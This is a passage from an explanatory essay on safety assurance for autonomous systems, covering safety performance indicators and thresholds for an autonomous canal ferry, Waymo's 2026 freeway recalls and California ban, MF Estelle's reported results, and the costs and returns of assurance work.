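Operators also adapt, and their overtrust can weaken the case. Glomsrud and Bach expect complacency to grow as an autonomous system becomes part of everyday life, and they want frequent checks or live data to catch it. An operator who has watched 10,000 uneventful crossings may respond to an emergency more slowly than one who has watched 100, even with the same equipment.

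### Attaching a measurement to each claim

The usual remedy is a safety performance indicator, a measurement taken in operation that shows whether a claim in the case still holds. The ferry team could use such indicators as follows:

1. Choose a measurement for each important claim, and for each assumption behind it.
2. Set a threshold before the service starts, and name the person who has to act when a measurement crosses it.
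3. Investigate every such breach, and restrict the service in the meantime if people could get hurt.
4. Revise the claim, the system or the conditions in which the system may operate, depending on the cause.
5. Gather new evidence that the change worked, and review every other claim that the change affects.

With invented thresholds, part of the ferry's list might look like this:

| Claim or assumption | Indicator | Threshold | First response |
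|---|---|---|---|
| The ferry stays at least 20 metres from other boats | Closer passes, measured from the shore | 3 in 5,000 crossings | Investigate, with an operator on board until the cause is clear |
| The current is weak enough for accurate positioning | Current at the quay | Any reading above the limit | Suspend crossings |
| The canal contains only the kinds of craft the team tested | Objects that the software can't classify | Twice the rate in the trials | Review the recordings |
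| Operators notice faults | Planted faults that operators miss | 2 in 50 | Retrain operators and give each one fewer ferries |

The first measurement comes from the shore because if the ferry's own cameras fail to detect a kayak, the ferry's log will show no problem with the crossing. An indicator that depends on the same sensors as the claim can miss the failures that matter most, so the team needs an independent source, such as a camera on the quay or a phone number kayakers can call.

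### Three breaches in 5,000 crossings

Suppose the team claims that the ferry comes within 20 metres of another boat on at most one crossing in 10,000. In the first 5,000 crossings, it does so three times. These figures are invented.

If the true rate were exactly one in 10,000, the team would expect 0.5 breaches in 5,000 crossings. The chance of three or more would be 1 − e^(−0.5)(1 + 0.5 + 0.125), or about 1.4%. The team should re-examine the claim, although bad luck is possible. Its best estimate of the rate is now six in 10,000, with a plausible range of about 1.2 to 17.5 in 10,000.

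The calculation assumes that breaches happen independently. If all three occurred during one regatta, the evidence of a general problem would be weaker, but the team would have learned that it can't run the ferry during regattas.

A threshold of three also misses many problems. If the true rate were three times the claimed one, the ferry would reach the threshold in only about 19% of 5,000-crossing periods. A lower threshold would catch more problems but cause more false alarms. Even with the threshold at three, a ferry that just met its claim would have about a 13% chance of at least one false alarm over ten such periods. The team would therefore benefit from also tracking a more common event, such as passes within 25 metres, which would give an earlier warning.

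Suppose the investigation finds that all three breaches involved the new paddleboards, which the sensing system's contract never covered. The team now has three options:

- It can revise the claim and promise less, but then it has to go back to whoever decided how much risk was acceptable.
- It can retrain the vision system on paddleboards.
- It can suspend the service while the rental shop is open, which costs passengers their summer afternoons.

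If the team retrains the vision system, it needs evidence that the new version works. Collecting that evidence from ordinary service would take 30,000 crossings without a breach, or more than four years at the pace of milliAmpere 2's public trial. Staged encounters are faster. If the ferry kept its distance in 300 realistic encounters with paddleboards, the team could claim that fewer than 1% of such encounters lead to a breach. If paddleboards turn up on one crossing in 100, they would cause a breach on fewer than one crossing in 10,000. That limit is the whole allowance for every kind of boat, so the team would want several times as many encounters.

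### Cases that take in live data

In a dynamic assurance case, software connects the claims to live data and flags any claim that has lost its support. If the current in the canal rose above its limit, the software would flag the claim about positioning, then the claim about distance that depends on it, and the operator could stop the ferry within seconds. The Research Council of Norway's *Scalable Autonomy for Urban Passenger Ferries* describes SCAPE, a project led by Zeabuz that built one of the necessary parts, a system that continuously monitors a ferry's health and safety.

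Live data work best for assumptions that people can measure directly, such as wind or current. They are much less useful for rare events, because a claim about one crossing in 10,000 takes months to check however quickly the data arrive. The software monitors only what people have set it up to monitor, and data from a broken sensor can look the same as data from a quiet canal unless the software checks that each sensor is still working.

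It is even harder to know whether the team can be as confident in the current version of the ferry as it was in earlier ones. Suppose the ferry has made 50,000 crossings without a breach when the team installs a new planner. If all of those crossings counted in full, the team could be 95% confident that breaches occur on fewer than one crossing in about 16,700. If each counted for only a tenth, the team could claim only one in about 1,700. The claim of one in 10,000 still holds if an old crossing counts for at least 0.6 of a new one. Engineers have to estimate that fraction by comparing the two versions, because no live feed can supply it on the day of the update.

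A case that changes every day also creates a problem for the regulator, who approved a particular version. Topcu and colleagues want arguments to adapt continually, in a way that everyone involved can follow. One workable rule would let the software tighten the operating limits by itself but require a person to loosen them, along with an outside reviewer for major changes.

### Waymo's freeway suspensions

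Waymo's problems on freeways in 2026 tested this process on a real fleet. The company had extended its driverless service to freeways around San Francisco, Los Angeles and Phoenix in 2025. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which Waymo filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator, records six occasions on 11 and 19 April 2026 when cars in Phoenix drove past signs for closed ramps into construction zones. It also records that on 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones that marked closed lanes.

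According to the filing, the software may have failed to recognise the construction zone, or it may have given too much priority to avoiding other hazards on the freeway. The second possibility shows how danger can arise when requirements interact, since a car can enter a closed lane because it is trying to avoid something else.

Waymo's first response followed the right order. Its Field Safety Committee met the day after the May incidents and restricted freeway driving until engineers had found and addressed the causes. On 8 June, its Safety Board decided to recall 3,871 vehicles. The new software was meant to recognise construction zones better, give them higher priority and slow the car when it might be in one. Waymo also changed its operations so that staff could identify planned closures in advance and help cars that entered one.

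Waymo began installing the software on 16 June and began returning to freeways nine days later. Its cars were not due back on Bay Area freeways until around the end of July, according to *Waymos Set to Return to SF Freeways Following Mishaps, Recall* (Barmann, 2026).

*Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports eight more incidents in closed lanes after the fix, between 1 October and 6 November. Waymo updated its software again on 6 November to reduce the cars' exposure to closed lanes (Wilkins, 2026, *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles*). Three days later, three more cars drove into lanes that workers had closed with cones.

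On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from all the state's freeways. It called them an "imminent hazard" because they kept entering active work zones, according to the Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). The department also cited a 6 November incident in which a car tried to get past highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic. In KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*, a department spokesperson says the new incidents came after the restrictions and corrective actions that followed the May incidents.

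Waymo then paused its freeway rides in the rest of the country. In *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, Potter lists five affected areas out of the 15 metropolitan areas where Waymo runs driverless rides: the Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin. Rides on city streets continued, as did freeway tests with a specialist behind the wheel.

On 19 November, Waymo filed two recalls, which Rivers reports appear to cover its whole fleet of 4,488 vehicles. One concerns closed freeway lanes, and Waymo was still working on a permanent remedy at the end of the month. The other concerns people directing traffic by hand. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that this second recall followed a collision in which a car obeyed an officer's directions and something then briefly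 blocked the officer from view. Waymo had finished the update for that recall on 6 November.

### Which claims the incidents put in doubt

| Claim | What happened | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| The cars recognise closed freeway lanes and stay out of them | 13 entries in spring and 11 in autumn | In serious doubt |
| The June update solved the problem | All 11 autumn entries came after it | False |
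| The cars respond correctly to people directing traffic | One car tried to pass a police roadblock, and another crashed after following an officer's directions | In doubt on freeways; updated for intersections |
| The cars stay stopped for school buses | Most of the violations under investigation came after Waymo's fix | In doubt |
| The cars have far fewer injury crashes than human drivers on the roads compared | Waymo reports no collisions or injuries in the freeway incidents | Not in doubt |

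The last row is consistent with the others because Waymo's crash comparison leaves out human driving on freeways, so it never supported a claim about closed lanes there. An indicator based on crashes would also have missed the problem, since none of the 24 entries led to a crash. The regulator acted on a near miss for construction workers, and a good indicator would call for action on such near misses.

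The school-bus claim has a similar history to the freeway one. In December 2025, Waymo filed a recall because cars that had stopped for a school bus would start moving again while its lights were still flashing, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). NHTSA is now investigating whether the new software failed to prevent this. Waymo's claims that particular fixes work may therefore be a bigger problem than its claims about driving.

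Those claims are hard to support. The 13 entries in spring fell on only three dates, because one badly handled closure can trap several cars. If a fleet enters closed lanes on one night a month on average, it needs three months of similar driving without an entry before anyone can be 95% confident that an update has reduced the rate. Nine days after starting the June update, Waymo can't have had this evidence from driverless freeway trips, so it must have relied mostly on simulation and other tests.

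Entries into construction zones per 1,000 closures encountered would be a more informative measure than entries per mile, because a month with few entries may just have had little roadwork. Waymo also needs reports from police and road crews, since a car that doesn't recognise a construction zone can't log that it has entered one.

Waymo described the episodes as "largely isolated incidents", according to Potter. That is hard to accept for 11 entries in less than six weeks, all of the kind that the June recall was supposed to prevent. Waymo did react within a day in May, and nobody was hurt. But the public can't tell whether Waymo's own process would have stopped freeway rides in November without the state's order, because its recall filing for the first suspension gives no threshold for restricting service.

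Changing the permitted conditions is often the quickest response, because it doesn't depend on new software. Waymo did this in November by taking its cars off freeways. In the spring, it had tightened the weather conditions in which its cars could operate, as an interim measure in a recall of 3,791 vehicles that might slow down but then drive into standing water (NHTSA, 2026). Such limits protect people only if somebody can reliably tell when the conditions apply, and it is harder to tell whether a road is about to flood than whether a car is on a freeway.

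California will lift its ban once Waymo demonstrates effective corrective action. According to Potter, the department wants proof that the cars can reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards, and has set no timetable. The department should ask for evidence from many kinds of closures, including kinds the engineers did not use to develop the fix.

### What MF Estelle has delivered

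A ferry that never hits anything can still fail to deliver what its owners promised, so the team should give each claim about value an indicator and a threshold too. MF Estelle, the ferry in Stockholm, is the best place to look for such evidence because it has carried passengers for years rather than weeks. The ferry company Torghatten launched it in June 2023 with Zeabuz's software. The SCAPE project, which ran from 2021 to 2025, describes the results in its entry with the Research Council of Norway:

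| Promise | What the project reports | Figures it doesn't give |
|---|---|---|
| People will use the ferry | It has carried "thousands of passengers" | Passengers per day, and how many come back after a first ride |
| The technology is reliable | Docking and collision avoidance "have proven reliable" over two years | Cancelled departures, and how often a person had to take over |
| The ferry needs no captain | It is "highly automated", and a prototype control centre exists in Trondheim | Crossings without an operator on board |
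| The service is cost-effective | It describes the service as cost-effective | Running cost per passenger |
| It cuts traffic and pollution | The electric ferry produces no emissions as it sails | How passengers would otherwise have travelled, and emissions from building and charging the ferry |

The project's partners had a strong incentive to present it well, and the entry contains no measured result that outsiders could check. "Thousands" of passengers is especially vague. It could mean anything from 2,000 to 10,000, or about 3 to 14 a day over two years of daily service. The free trial of milliAmpere 2 carried more than 1,500 people in three weeks, or about 70 a day, though many probably came out of curiosity.

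The project presents a city ferry with no captain at the helm as "now a reality", but Glomsrud and Bach described the ferry in 2025 as still in testing and not yet fully autonomous. While an operator remains on board, the owner pays for both the crew and the autonomy. Moving that operator to a control room doesn't save much if they still watch only one ferry. The saving comes when one operator can safely supervise several ferries, so a single ferry can't demonstrate it.

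An operator on board also makes the safety record harder to interpret. Two years without a collision could mean that the software handled everything, or that an attentive operator prevented ten collisions. A count of takeovers, with the reason for each, would distinguish the two and show whether the system could run without an operator.

The claim about emissions depends on what the ferry replaces. Suppose 10,000 passengers cross, and each would otherwise have driven three kilometres in a car that emits 150 grams of carbon dioxide per kilometre. The ferry then avoids 4.5 tonnes, before counting its own electricity and construction. If only one passenger in ten would have driven and the rest would have walked or cycled, it avoids less than half a tonne. These figures are invented, but a short survey on the quay could provide real ones.

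The hardest question is whether autonomy adds anything to an ordinary ferry. A conventional electric ferry also avoids exhaust fumes and shortens the trip, and a footbridge is open all night and has no cancelled crossings. Stockholm could cheaply compare autonomous with conventional operation by having a crew steer MF Estelle by hand in alternate weeks and measuring punctuality, energy use, staff hours and passenger numbers. Comparing the ferry with a bridge requires construction and maintenance costs over decades, and an estimate of the value of keeping the water open to tall boats. Nobody can complete either comparison until a ferry has run for a long time without an operator on board, because that is the service the developers promised.

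### What assurance costs and what it returns

Assurance takes money and time that the developer could spend on the ferry itself, so the same test should apply to it. Published figures are sparse. SCAPE's grant of 15.9 million Norwegian kroner paid for developing sensors, navigation software and a control centre, with no separate sum for assurance. DNV's team did not report how many hours it spent on the ferry's case. Diemert and Weber's estimate of 13 to 26 hours covers only scoring the confidence in an average case, which is a small part of writing one.

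Topcu and colleagues argue that too little assurance is also expensive. They list longer development, more repairs after delivery, insurance that is unavailable or unaffordable, and benefits that arrive late or never. They also claim that "no good can come from autonomy without proper assurance". This is too strong, since milliAmpere 2 gave people useful rides while its assurance case was still unfinished, and their findings include no figures for these costs. They acknowledge, too, that very strict requirements could stifle innovation.

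Waymo's suspensions give some idea of how delay affects a service. The first restrictions on freeway driving lasted about five weeks, or about ten in the Bay Area, before the second suspension began in November. Each week meant slower trips and lost fares, but the filing on the first recall doesn't estimate the loss. Better testing of the June update might have avoided the second suspension, or it might have just kept the cars off freeways for longer in the summer. Evidence has direct commercial value here because California won't reopen its freeways to Waymo without it.

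Suppose, as an invented example, that an assurance case costs a ferry company 20 million kroner and delays the launch by a year, losing another 5 million in fares. A serious accident would cost 200 million. Assurance then pays for itself only if it lowers the chance of such an accident by at least 12.5 percentage points, for instance from 15% to 2.5%.

Reusing the case lowers the cost per ferry. If the company builds ten similar ferries and each case after the first costs 4 million, the total is 61 million including the delay, or about 6 million per ferry. A reduction of about 3 percentage points per ferry is then enough. But every new canal has different boats, currents and quays, so a company that copies its modules without checking their assumptions would save money by giving up much of the protection.

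This calculation depends on how much assurance lowers the chance of an accident, which nobody has measured well. The developer can at least record how many hazards the work uncovered, what it would have cost to fix them after launch and which evidence it reused. The calculation also counts only the company's losses. Passengers would lose far more than their fares in an accident, so assurance that costs the developer more than it saves may still be worth requiring. For a publicly subsidised ferry, the city could pay for part of the assurance and in return demand the passenger counts, takeover records and running costs that MF Estelle's published results leave out.
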